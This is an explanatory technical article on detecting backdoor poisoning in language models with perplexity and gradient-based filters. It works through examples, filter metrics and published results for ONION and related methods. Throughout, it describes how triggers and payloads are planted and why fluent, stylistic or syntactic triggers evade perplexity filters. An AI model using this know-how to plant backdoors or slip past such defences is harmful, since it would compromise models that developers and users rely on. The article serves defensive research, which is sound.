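# Detecting backdoor poisoning in language models with perplexity and gradient measures

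## What is backdoor poisoning, and what do perplexity and gradients measure?

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training data that teach it a hidden behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class they had chosen. Language models are an obvious next target because their developers scrape much of the training text from the web.

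Researchers have proposed two signals for finding the planted examples, or the models trained on them. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and the gradient measures how training on an example would change the model. Both take little compute and come from calculations already used to train language models, and neither requires the defender to know what the attacker planted.

### A harmless backdoor

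Suppose a garden centre fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on 10,000 pairs of questions and answers about plants. A prankster gets 200 doctored pairs into the set, in which each question ends with "copper teapot" and each answer ends with "Long live the begonias." After training, the model gives sound advice on tomatoes and slugs, but when a question contains "copper teapot", it adds "Long live the begonias" to its advice.

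The words "copper teapot" are the trigger, the begonia sentence is the payload, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) defines it the same way, as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole contaminated dataset. The attack success rate is the share of new questions containing the trigger whose answers carry the payload. If the prankster asks 500 such questions and 470 of the answers carry it, the rate is 94%. To save effort, the prankster might write ten doctored pairs and make twenty copies of each with a word or two altered. Such copies are called near-duplicates.

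The garden centre is unlikely to notice any of this from ordinary use, because a stealthy backdoor doesn't change clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free prompts that a model answers correctly. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports this measure alongside attack success. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases alone.

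A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests its filter on rare letter strings such as "cf", a fixed sentence, separate words scattered over different parts of the prompt, and a Biblical writing style. A stray "cf" might stand out statistically, but it is much less clear what would stand out in a question written in the style of the Bible.

### From probabilities to perplexity

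A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

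The probability of a whole text $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is the product of these next-token probabilities, each conditional on everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

This product shrinks with every token, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one, and the raw number is useless for comparing the two. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of length, and flipping the sign makes the result positive. What comes out is the loss:

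$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Training a language model consists of adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, so that this quantity falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which undoes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=e^{L}=P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

The two carry the same information and rank texts in the same order, but perplexity is easier to interpret. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as though the model were picking among fifty equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model predicts every token with certainty.

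Now take a text of four tokens, "water the roses daily", and suppose the model gives each token a probability of 1/2. The product is 1/16, and the perplexity is 2. Replace "roses" with a rare token to which the model gives a probability of 1/8,192, and leave the other three at 1/2. (That is generous, because an odd word usually makes the next one harder to predict as well.) The product drops to 1/65,536, and the perplexity becomes

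$$65{,}536^{1/4}=16.$$

One token out of four has raised the perplexity of the whole text eightfold, which is the intuition behind using perplexity to look for inserted triggers. The effect is much smaller in a longer text. If the same rare token appears in a text of 400 tokens, and all the others have probability 1/2, the perplexity rises only from 2 to about 2.04, because the average spreads one bad prediction over 400 positions.

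A perplexity score also depends on which tokens are averaged. Developers who fine-tune a model on questions and answers often compute the loss only on the answer, with the question as context. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the fine-tuning loss this way. If perplexity is computed the same way on the garden-centre data, the average includes the begonias in the answer but not "copper teapot" in the question, which affects the score only as context.

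Perplexities from different set-ups can be compared only with care. Jurafsky and Martin recommend comparing only models that cut text into tokens in the same way. Even for the same model and text, perplexity can change with how the text is divided into blocks. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores the benchmark text WikiText-2 with GPT-2 Large, which can read 1,024 tokens at a time. Cutting the text into separate blocks of that length gives a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the blocks by half, which gives the model more context for each prediction, lowers it to 16.44. A defender therefore cannot use a threshold set under one procedure with the other.

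### The per-example gradient

Perplexity measures how well the model currently predicts an example, while the gradient describes how training on that example would change the model. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss on the example changes as that weight changes. A large positive entry means that slightly increasing the weight would make the model's prediction of the example much worse, so training on it will push the weight down.

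The gradient norm squeezes the list into one number, its overall length. For an input $x$ with the desired output $y$, a loss $\ell$ and weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, it is

$$\|g(x,y)\|=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial\,\ell(x,y)}{\partial w_j}\right)^{2}}.$$

The norm of a gradient measures its size but not its direction. In a model with only two weights, examples with gradients (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5, even though they pull the weights in opposite directions. A training step adds up the gradients of a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short distance in the direction opposite to the total. If these two examples were the whole batch, the total would be zero and the weights would not move.

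That is why an example can have a large gradient norm but little influence. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, showed for image classifiers that removing one example from a batch changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. The constant is the same whichever example is removed. A small norm therefore guarantees a small influence at that point in training, but a large norm does not guarantee a large influence because, as they note, large gradients may cancel. They wanted to use the norm to decide which training images a developer could drop without harm. Norms taken early in a single training run did not rank the images usefully, but averaging them over runs from different random starting weights did.

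A gradient depends on both the example and the model's weights, so the same example can have a large gradient in one model and almost none in another. Perplexity also depends on both. A poisoned example's perplexity or gradient norm is therefore meaningful only when we name the scoring model, which is the model that computes it.

Computing a gradient takes more computation than computing perplexity, because it needs a backward pass through the model as well as a forward one. Standard training software also adds up the gradients of a batch instead of reporting each example's gradient separately. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) gives a shortcut for computing each example's gradient norm. Taking the gradient for only part of the model also saves computation. Zhao and colleagues use only the last weight matrix, which turns the model's internal state into scores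 for the vocabulary.

### What the defender holds

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sorts defences into those that inspect examples and those that inspect models. That division is too coarse for perplexity and gradients because it doesn't specify which model computes the scores. A defender can use these measures in four ways, which require different resources.

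| What the defender does | Training data | Model under suspicion | Trusted clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the data with a clean model | Needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Scores the data with a model trained on it | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Compares a suspect model with a clean one on ordinary text | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Watches a finished model's inputs and outputs | Not needed | Needed | Only for some detectors |

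A developer can score examples with a clean model before any training. Zhao and colleagues use the model that the developer is about to fine-tune to compute a gradient for each example in the untrusted dataset, then discard the suspicious examples. The developer has to trust that the starting model is clean.

A defender without a trusted model can train on all the data, including the poison, and then use the resulting model to score the same data. This takes two training runs, the first of which may produce an unusable model, while the second uses only the data left after filtering. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), a study of poisoned code-completion models, scores files with both clean and poisoned models. It flags the files with the highest perplexity under the clean model and those with the lowest under the poisoned one, so a defender who confuses the two settings would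 discard the wrong files.

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to score. If they have a clean counterpart, they can run both models on ordinary, trigger-free text and look for a difference in perplexity. Good counterparts are hard to find. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* creates one by fine-tuning the same starting model with identical settings on only the clean files, which an outsider could not do. Khilar considers a more realistic case, in which the auditor has the suspect model's weights, its base model, and about five ordinary fine-tunes of that base. The auditor compares the weights without running the suspect model.

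The remaining option is to monitor the finished model as it generates answers, which can require little beyond the model itself. Wang and colleagues' detector tracks the probability of the model's top-ranked token throughout the answer and needs no second model. CleanGen, a competing method they describe, needs a clean model with the same vocabulary. *Unmasking Backdoors* assumes that the defender has the suspect model and a private set of clean test examples, but no trusted model. The drawback of monitoring answers is that there is nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger.

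Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, while computing perplexity requires only the probability of each token in the text. Customers of a commercial service may not be able to get even these probabilities. According to Wang and colleagues, most such services reveal them for only the few top-ranked tokens.

### Counting what a filter catches

A data filter gives every example a score and discards those beyond some threshold. Suppose the garden centre runs one over its 10,000 examples, and it flags 500 of them:

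| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Clean | 350 | 9,450 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches, here 150 out of 200, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, 150 out of 500, or 30%. The removal rate is the share of the whole dataset that the filter removes, 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. Precision equals recall times the poison rate divided by the removal rate (0.75 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.30).

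Recall is hard to interpret without the removal rate, because a filter that discards everything has perfect recall. Discarding 5% of the examples at random would, on average, catch 5% of the poison with a precision of 2%, so this invented filter does fifteen times better than chance. To account for the removal rate, *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* reports the recall from discarding 2% of the data and how much data a defender would have to discard to reach a recall of 80% or 100%.

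Wang and colleagues call recall the true positive rate. Their false positive rate is the share of clean examples that a detector flags, which in this example is 350 out of 9,800, or 3.6%. Even when this rate is low, precision can be low if poisoned examples are rare. If the poison rate fell from 2% to 0.1% while recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall from 30% to about 2%, meaning that only about one in fifty of the examples the filter discards would be poisoned.

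The 50 poisoned examples that the filter missed make up about 0.5% of the data that the garden centre keeps. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports attack success above 80% in most of its experiments at a poison rate of 0.1%. Those experiments used models that summarise program code, so the figure may not apply to gardening questions. Still, a filter that catches three quarters of the poison could easily leave the backdoor working.

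## Does poisoned text look unusual to a clean model?

When the prankster adds "copper teapot" to the end of a question about slugs, nothing before those words makes them likely, so a clean model should predict the question less well than it would without them. Perplexity filtering relies on this. The defender measures how poorly a clean model predicts each training example, sorts the examples from worst predicted to best, and then either reads the top of the list or discards it.

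A clean model's perplexity can reveal poisoned text only if the trigger makes the text less fluent and the loss of fluency is large compared with the ordinary differences between unpoisoned texts. Inserted nonsense words easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet, even for them.

### Two early tests

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tested the filter on poisoned examples that should have been easy to spot. Their attack made a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, give a positive label to any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die". Because a defender could find the poisoned examples by searching the training data for that title, the attack used an automated method to replace words in them until none of the title's words remained. The replacements left visible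 damage, such as the phrase "j youth delicious" in the middle of a review.

Wallace and colleagues put 50 of these examples among 6,970 training sentences and ranked the sentences by perplexity under GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The 622 highest-ranked sentences, about 9% of the data, contained an average of 18 of the 50 poisoned examples across three trigger phrases. That is a recall of 36%, about four times that of a random selection of the same size. The precision was about 3%, since the other 604 sentences were clean.

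A simpler attack in the same study kept the film title in the poisoned examples. One of these said that the film "is a big fat waste of time" and carried a positive label. The sentence is fluent, and only its label is wrong. GPT-2 doesn't score labels, so a perplexity filter should miss such examples. Fifty of them gave an attack success rate of 100%, against 49% for fifty of the garbled ones. The perplexity filter was therefore catching some of the weaker poison, which was garbled only because the attacker wanted to evade a different check.

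Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, ranked examples in a similar way for a more typical trigger, the letters "cf" inserted at a random place in the text. They used SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences and phrases, with 60,614 training examples. A defender would have to inspect about 20,000 of them, a third of the set, to find 80% of the poison. Only 3 of the 100 most surprising examples were poisoned. When the trigger was a random number in brackets, such as "(42)", they estimate the defender would have to inspect 35,000 to 40,000 examples, which is not much better than reading the data in random order.

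Three poisoned examples in a hundred may still be well above chance. The simplest attack in the same paper needed fewer than 300 poisoned examples to succeed every time. If there were 300 in this test, a random hundred would contain about 0.5 on average. So "cf" does push sentences up the list, but a lot of clean text already ranks high.

### Why honest text fills the top of the list

One of the unpoisoned reviews that Wallace and colleagues found near the top of the perplexity ranking reads "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites". It has an unusual opening, a puzzling "#9" and a verb that rarely describes films. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is, whatever the reason, and clean text can be unexpected because of names, slang, misspellings, technical terms or a second language.

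Short texts also cause false alarms, because a model has little context when it predicts the first few words. SST-2 contains many fragments cut from longer sentences. Gupta and Krishna quote one, "The extravagant confidence of the exiled aristocracy", which has no verb. Wallace and colleagues left such fragments out of their ranking, but Gupta and Krishna kept them, judging by the size of their training set. The fragments probably fill many of the top places in Gupta and Krishna's list.

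How much this matters depends on the spread of the honest scores. Suppose that the losses of honest examples follow a bell curve, and that the filter discards everything above their 95th percentile, so that it loses 5% of the honest data. Suppose also that the trigger raises an example's loss by $s$ standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The recall is then

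$$\text{recall}=1-\Phi(1.645-s),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and 1.645 is the position of the 95th percentile.

| Rise in loss, in standard deviations | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |

On this model, the result of Wallace and colleagues corresponds to a rise in loss of about one standard deviation. If a stronger trigger raised the loss by two standard deviations, the filter would catch 128 of the 200 poisoned examples in the garden centre's 10,000. It would also flag 490 honest examples, so about four out of five discarded examples would be harmless. The filter would probably do worse on real text than the bell curve implies, because honest data usually include a long tail of very strange examples.

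### The same trigger in a sentence and in a document

The rise in loss also depends on the length of the text, since a long text dilutes a few surprising tokens.

Suppose a clean model gives each ordinary token a probability of 1/32, so that ordinary text has a perplexity of 32. The trigger consists of three tokens, each with a probability of 1/32,768, which makes them 1,024 times less likely than the tokens around them. If a text of $n$ tokens includes $k$ odd ones, each with an extra loss of $\Delta$, the odd tokens multiply the perplexity by

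$$e^{k\Delta/n}.$$

Here $k=3$ and $\Delta=\log 1{,}024\approx 6.93$. In a 20-token sentence, the perplexity rises by a factor of $e^{1.04}\approx 2.83$, from 32 to about 90. In a 1,000-token document, it rises by a factor of $e^{0.021}\approx 1.02$, from 32 to 32.7. For comparison, Hugging Face's two ways of dividing the same WikiText-2 text into blocks gave perplexities that differed by 18%. To multiply the document's perplexity by 2.83, the attacker would need 150 such tokens instead of three.

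To apply the recall formula to these rises, we assume that the losses of honest texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a text one standard deviation above average has about 1.65 times the typical perplexity. The trigger then raises the short sentence's loss by about two standard deviations, and the filter catches 67% of the poison. It raises the long document's loss by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the filter catches 5.4%, compared with 5% if it discarded documents at random. Long documents may well vary less than sentences do, since averaging smooths out unusual passages, but even halving the standard deviation would only raise recall to about 6%.

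One remedy is to cut the document into 50 windows of 20 tokens and score it by the most surprising one. The trigger regains its full effect on the score if it falls inside a single window, but a clean document now has 50 chances to be flagged. If the threshold flags 5% of clean windows, and the windows are independent, it flags 92% of clean documents. To bring that down to 5%, the defender would have to raise the threshold until it flags only one clean window in a thousand, and many triggers would then score below it.

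### ONION, which tests one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares each sentence with shortened versions of itself rather than with other texts, so a sentence's overall oddness doesn't count against it. The method is designed mainly for a trained classifier that may already contain a backdoor. It cleans each input before the classifier reads it, to try to remove any trigger.

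First, GPT-2 computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence. ONION then deletes the first word and computes the perplexity again, puts it back, deletes the second word, and so on to the end. If $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$, the suspicion score of that word is

$$f_i=p_0-p_i.$$

A large positive score means the sentence becomes much more fluent without the word. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The defender chooses the lowest threshold that doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy on clean validation sentences. Scoring a sentence of $n$ words requires $n+1$ perplexity calculations.

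This can work because deleting a trigger can lower the perplexity far more than deleting an ordinary word, as the earlier numbers illustrate. A 20-token sentence with one odd token of the same kind has a perplexity of 45.3. Deleting the odd token lowers it to 32, for a score of 13.3. Deleting an ordinary token raises it to 46.1, for a score of −0.8, because the odd token then has slightly more weight in the average. This example treats each token as a word and ignores the effect of a deletion on the words after it.

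The separation is less clean in real sentences. Qi and colleagues print a test sentence that includes the words "frowns on mn more than a few faces", where "mn" is the trigger. ONION deleted "mn", but it also deleted the ordinary word "screen" from earlier in the sentence. The classifier still gave the right answer.

#### The original results

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews, tweets and news articles. They attacked two kinds of classifier, BERT and an older recurrent network, using rare, medium-frequency and common words and a fixed sentence as triggers. On average, ONION lowered attack success by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean inputs by only 0.99 points.

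The average combines triggers with very different results. With BERT on SST-2, ONION cut attack success from 100% to 38% for rare words, but only to about 76% for the fixed sentence. ONION could also find common trigger words. On the news data, it did better against these (a fall of 87 points) than against rare words (48 points), presumably because an everyday word in the wrong place also disrupts a sentence.

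Qi and colleagues also examined why 38% of the rare-word attacks still succeeded after ONION's filtering. Each SST-2 test sentence contained one trigger word, and ONION removed it from 690 of 912 sentences, a recall of about 76%. The attack succeeded in all 222 sentences where ONION missed the trigger and in 18% of those where it removed the trigger, so missed triggers accounted for nearly two thirds of the successful attacks. Precision was 56%, so almost half of the words ONION deleted from poisoned sentences were not triggers. These were mostly rare words, as one would expect from a method based on perplexity.

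ONION can also clean a training set by deleting suspicious words from the examples while keeping the examples themselves. On SST-2 with BERT, this worked better against the rare-word trigger than cleaning the test inputs did, and reduced attack success from 100% to 13%. Against the fixed-sentence trigger, attack success fell only to 97%. Qi and colleagues explain that ONION rarely deletes every word of the trigger sentence, so the model learns to treat the leftover words as the trigger. A filter that discarded whole examples would avoid this problem if it could recognise the poisoned ones.

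#### A second team's rerun

When Gupta and Krishna ran the official ONION code on their own poisoned classifiers, it stopped most attacks but also made the classifiers much less accurate. On SST-2, a two-way task where guessing would get about half the answers right, attack success fell from 100% to 28.3% and accuracy fell from 95.3% to 59.5%. On a spam-detection dataset, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 65.8%. As a crude baseline, they also replaced a random half of the words in each input with words that BERT considered plausible in the same place. This reduced SST-2 accuracy less than ONION did, to 82.8%.

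Gupta and Krishna suggest that their test was harder because they used a single trigger word. They argue that the original tests used longer triggers, which could stop working if any part was removed. This can't explain the gap on SST-2, where Qi and colleagues also inserted just one word and lost less than one point of accuracy. The triggers also have no bearing on accuracy, which both teams measured on clean inputs. The threshold is a more likely cause. If it is too low for the text, ONION deletes many ordinary words, and a review without its adjectives is hard to classify. The original team tuned the threshold to preserve accuracy, which partly explains its small loss.

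### ONION on Llama-2-7B

BERT classifiers are small by current standards, and they produce a label instead of text. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested ONION on Llama-2-7B, a text-generating model from Meta with seven billion weights, as a baseline for their own gradient-based filter. They fine-tuned the model on four question-answering datasets at a poison rate of 10%. The payload was an invitation to click a link, added to the answer. The table gives the attack success rate with no defence and with ONION.

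| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 84.55% → 5.91% | 99.45% → 91.10% | 98.80% → 96.39% | 97.75% → 91.95% |
| Fixed sentence | 49.75% → 1.08% | 97.15% → 91.35% | 98.39% → 96.79% | 99.00% → 83.25% |
| Words in separate parts of the prompt | 91.38% → 1.48% | 93.95% → 17.55% | 94.98% → 92.97% | 95.85% → 52.95% |
| Biblical style | 99.02% → 92.62% | 99.50% → 99.25% | 99.00% → 97.79% | 99.10% → 97.65% |

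On WebQA, a set of questions typed into a search engine, ONION stopped nearly all attacks that used inserted text. On the other three datasets, more than 90% of the attacks that inserted a rare word such as "cf" still succeeded, even though ONION was designed to find such words. Its failures on large models are therefore not limited to attacks that use style.

Accuracy dropped in all sixteen settings, by between 8 and 25 points. On WebQA, it fell from 39.37% to 25.84% with the rare-word trigger and from 42.72% to 18.16% with the style trigger. In the second case, the defender would lose more than half of the model's correct answers, and the attack would still work nine times out of ten.

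The length of the prompts may explain part of the failure. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, say that defences using small language models, such as ONION, are impractical for the long inputs of generative models. The dilution arithmetic supports this. In a 1,000-token prompt, deleting the odd token from the earlier example lowers the perplexity by 0.22 instead of 13.3, so a threshold tuned on short sentences would never flag it. Ordinary words' scores also shrink, so a defender could lower the threshold for long prompts, but no single threshold would suit prompts of very different lengths. ONION would also need 1,001 perplexity calculations for that prompt.

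Length can't be the whole explanation, though. CoQA and NQ prompts include a passage to read, but FreebaseQA prompts, like those in WebQA, contain only an instruction and a question. With the rare-word trigger on FreebaseQA, accuracy fell from 63.25% to 51.30% while attack success stayed at 91.10%. ONION must have been deleting words that the model needed and leaving most of the triggers in place. FreebaseQA's trivia questions are full of names, and a name may well look more out of place to a small language model than "cf" does. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier finding that ONION's mistakes are mostly rare words.

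With ONION in place, triggers made of words in separate parts of the prompt succeeded less often than single rare words on all four datasets, and much less often on FreebaseQA and NQ. These triggers probably work only when all of their words are present, so ONION can disable them by removing any one of those words.

### Triggers with no odd word

The Biblical style trigger defeated ONION on every dataset. The attacker rewrites the entire question in the style of the Bible, so the backdoor doesn't depend on any single word, and no single deletion makes the text much more fluent. If ONION deletes "thou", for example, the rest of the question is still Biblical. The deletion also makes the sentence less grammatical, so its perplexity is likely to go up, which would give "thou" a negative suspicion score.

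An attacker can also use a syntactic trigger, rephrasing each poisoned example to follow a particular sentence pattern, such as an opening "when" clause followed by a comma and the main clause. "When the soil is dry, how often should I water the roses?" is an ordinary English sentence that could carry this trigger. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes ONION as effective against inserted text but weak against syntactic triggers, because they can no longer be detected from a change in perplexity.

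A fixed sentence is an intermediate case. Zhao and colleagues used "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", which is out of place in a trivia question, so a model may assign its first words a low probability. Each later word follows naturally from the ones before it. Deleting one word makes the sentence less fluent without removing the change of subject. This is why the fixed sentence was the most resistant trigger in most of the original ONION tests, and why the trigger words ONION missed could still plant a backdoor when it was used to clean the training data.

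Ranking whole examples by perplexity can also miss poisoned text. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) found in *AdvBDGen* that prompts with fluent triggers can have much the same perplexities as ordinary prompts, so a perplexity filter lets them through.

An example with a fluent trigger can still look unusual, because its payload may be surprising. In the garden centre's data, "Long live the begonias" is a strange way to end advice on slugs, even if the question looks normal. A defender could therefore score the answers as well as the questions, much as *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* scores whole files of program code. This would help against payloads that clash with their surroundings. But if the prankster's payload were plausible bad advice, such as watering cacti every day, the answer might be hardly more surprising than a correct one. In a classifier's dataset, the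 defender has even less to score, since the payload is just a label.

### A favourable result on Hindi text

By contrast, *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain perplexity filter roughly halved attack success on Hindi classifiers, even though the triggers were chosen to preserve fluency. The experiments used three classifiers, three datasets (film reviews, toxic comments and general sentiment) with between 1,750 and 5,600 training examples, and a target poison rate of 10%. One trigger was an uncommon Hindi word at a random position, and the other was a short everyday sentence at the end of the text, such as the Hindi for "I bought last week".

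The filter uses a language model to compute the perplexity of every training example, then discards those above the 95th percentile of perplexity in a clean validation set. The classifier trains on the rest. Layek and colleagues tried three scoring models separately, and the table gives the average attack success over the nine combinations of dataset and classifier.

| Trigger | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 |
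|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Everyday sentence | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

These reductions are substantial and appear in all nine combinations, but they are difficult to reconcile with how the researchers built the poison. Before adding a poisoned example, they checked that the trigger had raised its perplexity by no more than 2.5, and otherwise tried again or gave up. The average rise was 0.57 for the word trigger and 1.16 for the sentence trigger. If such small rises leave poisoned examples looking like clean ones, a filter at the 95th percentile should catch little more than 5% of them, or about 28 of the at most 560 in the largest dataset. It is hard to see how removing 28 and leaving more than 500 could halve the attack success rate.

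A rise of 2.5 could be conspicuous if perplexity starts low. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained mostly on English, often splits a single Hindi letter into several tokens. Some of these tokens are easy to predict from the ones before, which keeps perplexity low, and a rise of 2.5 would be large relative to a perplexity of 5. But this can't explain why filtering worked on the film reviews, where the uncommon word raised perplexity by only 0.03 on average, yet filtering with Gemma-2B still reduced attack success from 68.4% to 22% for one of the classifiers, XLM-RoBERTa.

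Layek and colleagues do not report recall, precision or the classifiers' accuracy after filtering, the figures that could resolve the puzzle. High recall would mean that the triggers were more visible than the perplexity check suggested. If recall was low, the drop in attack success must have some other cause, such as a filter that discarded far more data than intended or chance variation between training runs, which is a real possibility because the researchers list only one random seed.

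The published results also appear to contain errors. Three pairs of attack success and clean accuracy figures are repeated exactly for different combinations of classifier and trigger. For example, the classifier MuRIL has an attack success rate of 64.00% and an accuracy of 90.60% on the film reviews for both triggers. Three repeats among eighteen results suggest that somebody copied figures into the wrong cells, although a single repeat could easily be chance.

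Even if all the numbers are right, between 23% and 42% of the attacks still worked on average after filtering. The filter also needed several hundred clean sentences to set its threshold, and a defender who distrusts the whole dataset would have to get them elsewhere.

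## Why does a poisoned model find its own poison easy to predict?

A clean model assigns a low probability to "Long live the begonias" at the end of advice on slugs. Training on the poisoned data raises that probability, because the same payload appears 200 times, always after the same trigger. The clean answers have much less in common with one another, so the model's predictions improve less on them. The poisoned examples can therefore go from having some of the highest perplexities in the dataset to having some of the lowest, so a defender who uses the poisoned model to score the data should discard the examples with the lowest perplexity.

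Take an answer of 20 tokens, the last six of which are the payload. Suppose that before training, the model gives each ordinary token a probability of 1/32 and each payload token 1/1,024. The perplexity of the poisoned answer is then

$$\left(32^{14}\times 1{,}024^{6}\right)^{1/20}=2^{6.5}\approx 91,$$

compared with 32 for a clean answer. Now suppose that training raises the probability of an ordinary token to 1/16 and that of a payload token almost to 1. A clean answer has a perplexity of 16, while the poisoned one has

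$$\left(16^{14}\times 1^{6}\right)^{1/20}=2^{2.8}\approx 7.$$

Training on the poisoned data lowers the poisoned answer's perplexity from nearly three times that of a clean answer to less than half. The trigger makes the first word of the payload likely, and that word makes the rest easy to predict.

In principle, this reversed signal could catch poison that a clean model misses, because the trigger doesn't have to be odd. If the prankster wrote the questions in the style of the Bible and kept the begonias, the payload would still become easy to predict. But legitimate repetition has the same effect. If 200 genuine answers ended with "Always read the label before using a pesticide", a filter for low perplexity would probably flag those too.

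### Both directions on the same code

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger tried both directions in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, their October 2024 study of code-completion models. They fine-tuned CodeGen on about 3 GB of Python files from GitHub, in a single pass. The payload was insecure code, and the trigger was usually a comment such as a licence notice. Each contained about one token that varied from file to file. They attacked models of up to six billion weights but tested the data filters only on the smallest, with 350 million weights.

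How easily the model predicts the poison depends a great deal on how the poison was made. For each kind of insecure code, the poison came from just 40 ordinary files, each copied 210 times to reach a poison rate of 2%. Most of the copies contained an added trigger and payload, but copies of the same file were otherwise identical.

They first scored the data with the original, clean CodeGen. Discarding the 2% of files with the highest perplexity caught at most 3.18% of the poison, while discarding files at random would catch about 2%. A defender would have to discard at least 48% of the data to catch 80% of the poison. The files were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, which diluted the effect of the odd tokens on each file's perplexity.

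Next, they scored the same data with the poisoned model and discarded the files with the lowest perplexity. In nine of the ten settings they tested, discarding 2% of the data now caught between 47% and 60% of the poison, with a precision of 60% to 76%. The published precision and recall figures imply that poison made up about 2.5% of the scored data, so even a perfect filter that discarded 2% would have caught only about 80% of it. To reach a recall of 80%, the defender had to discard between 2.8% and 5.7% of the data. Reaching 100% required discarding between 6% and 71%, depending on the setting.

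Catching half of the poison might not achieve much, though. In one of these settings, the payload was a function that can let outsiders read files they shouldn't. When prompts contained the trigger, the poisoned model wrote this function in 66% of its completions. When Rubel and colleagues halved the poison rate to 1%, the model still wrote the function in 64% of them. The figure dropped to 13% only at a poison rate of 0.2%. To reach that rate, a filter would need to catch about 92% of the poison, but discarding 2% of the data caught only 51.5%.

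#### A score for single tokens

Since averaging over a long file hides so much, Rubel and colleagues also tried a score based on neighbouring tokens. Most of the trigger was the same in every poisoned file, so the poisoned model predicted it easily. The random token in the middle was impossible to predict. Plotted along the file, the loss should therefore be very low, jump at the random token, and fall again, and they print an example in which it does. They scored each file by its sharpest jump,

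$$S_1=\max_i \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_i}{\mathrm{PPL}_{i-1}},$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}_i$ is the perplexity of token $i$ alone, or one divided by its probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the next 1/10,000, the ratio is 9,900.

This did not work. Based on the precision figures, a defender would have to discard between 60% and 88% of the data to catch 80% of the poison, which is worse than discarding files at random in four of the ten settings. Ordinary code probably contains many similar jumps. For example, an opening quotation mark is often easy to predict, but the text after it may be a name or a password that appears nowhere else. One such jump is enough to make a clean file look poisoned, and a file of a thousand tokens has many chances to contain one.

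### What the filter was really finding

A poisoned model's low perplexity could mean that it has learned the backdoor or that it has seen nearly the same file 210 times. To separate these explanations, Rubel and colleagues built poisoned datasets with almost no near-duplicates. They pasted relevant functions into files that were all different, then added the trigger and payload as before. The attack became weaker, but in four of six settings the model still produced insecure code in 46% to 64% of its completions of triggered prompts.

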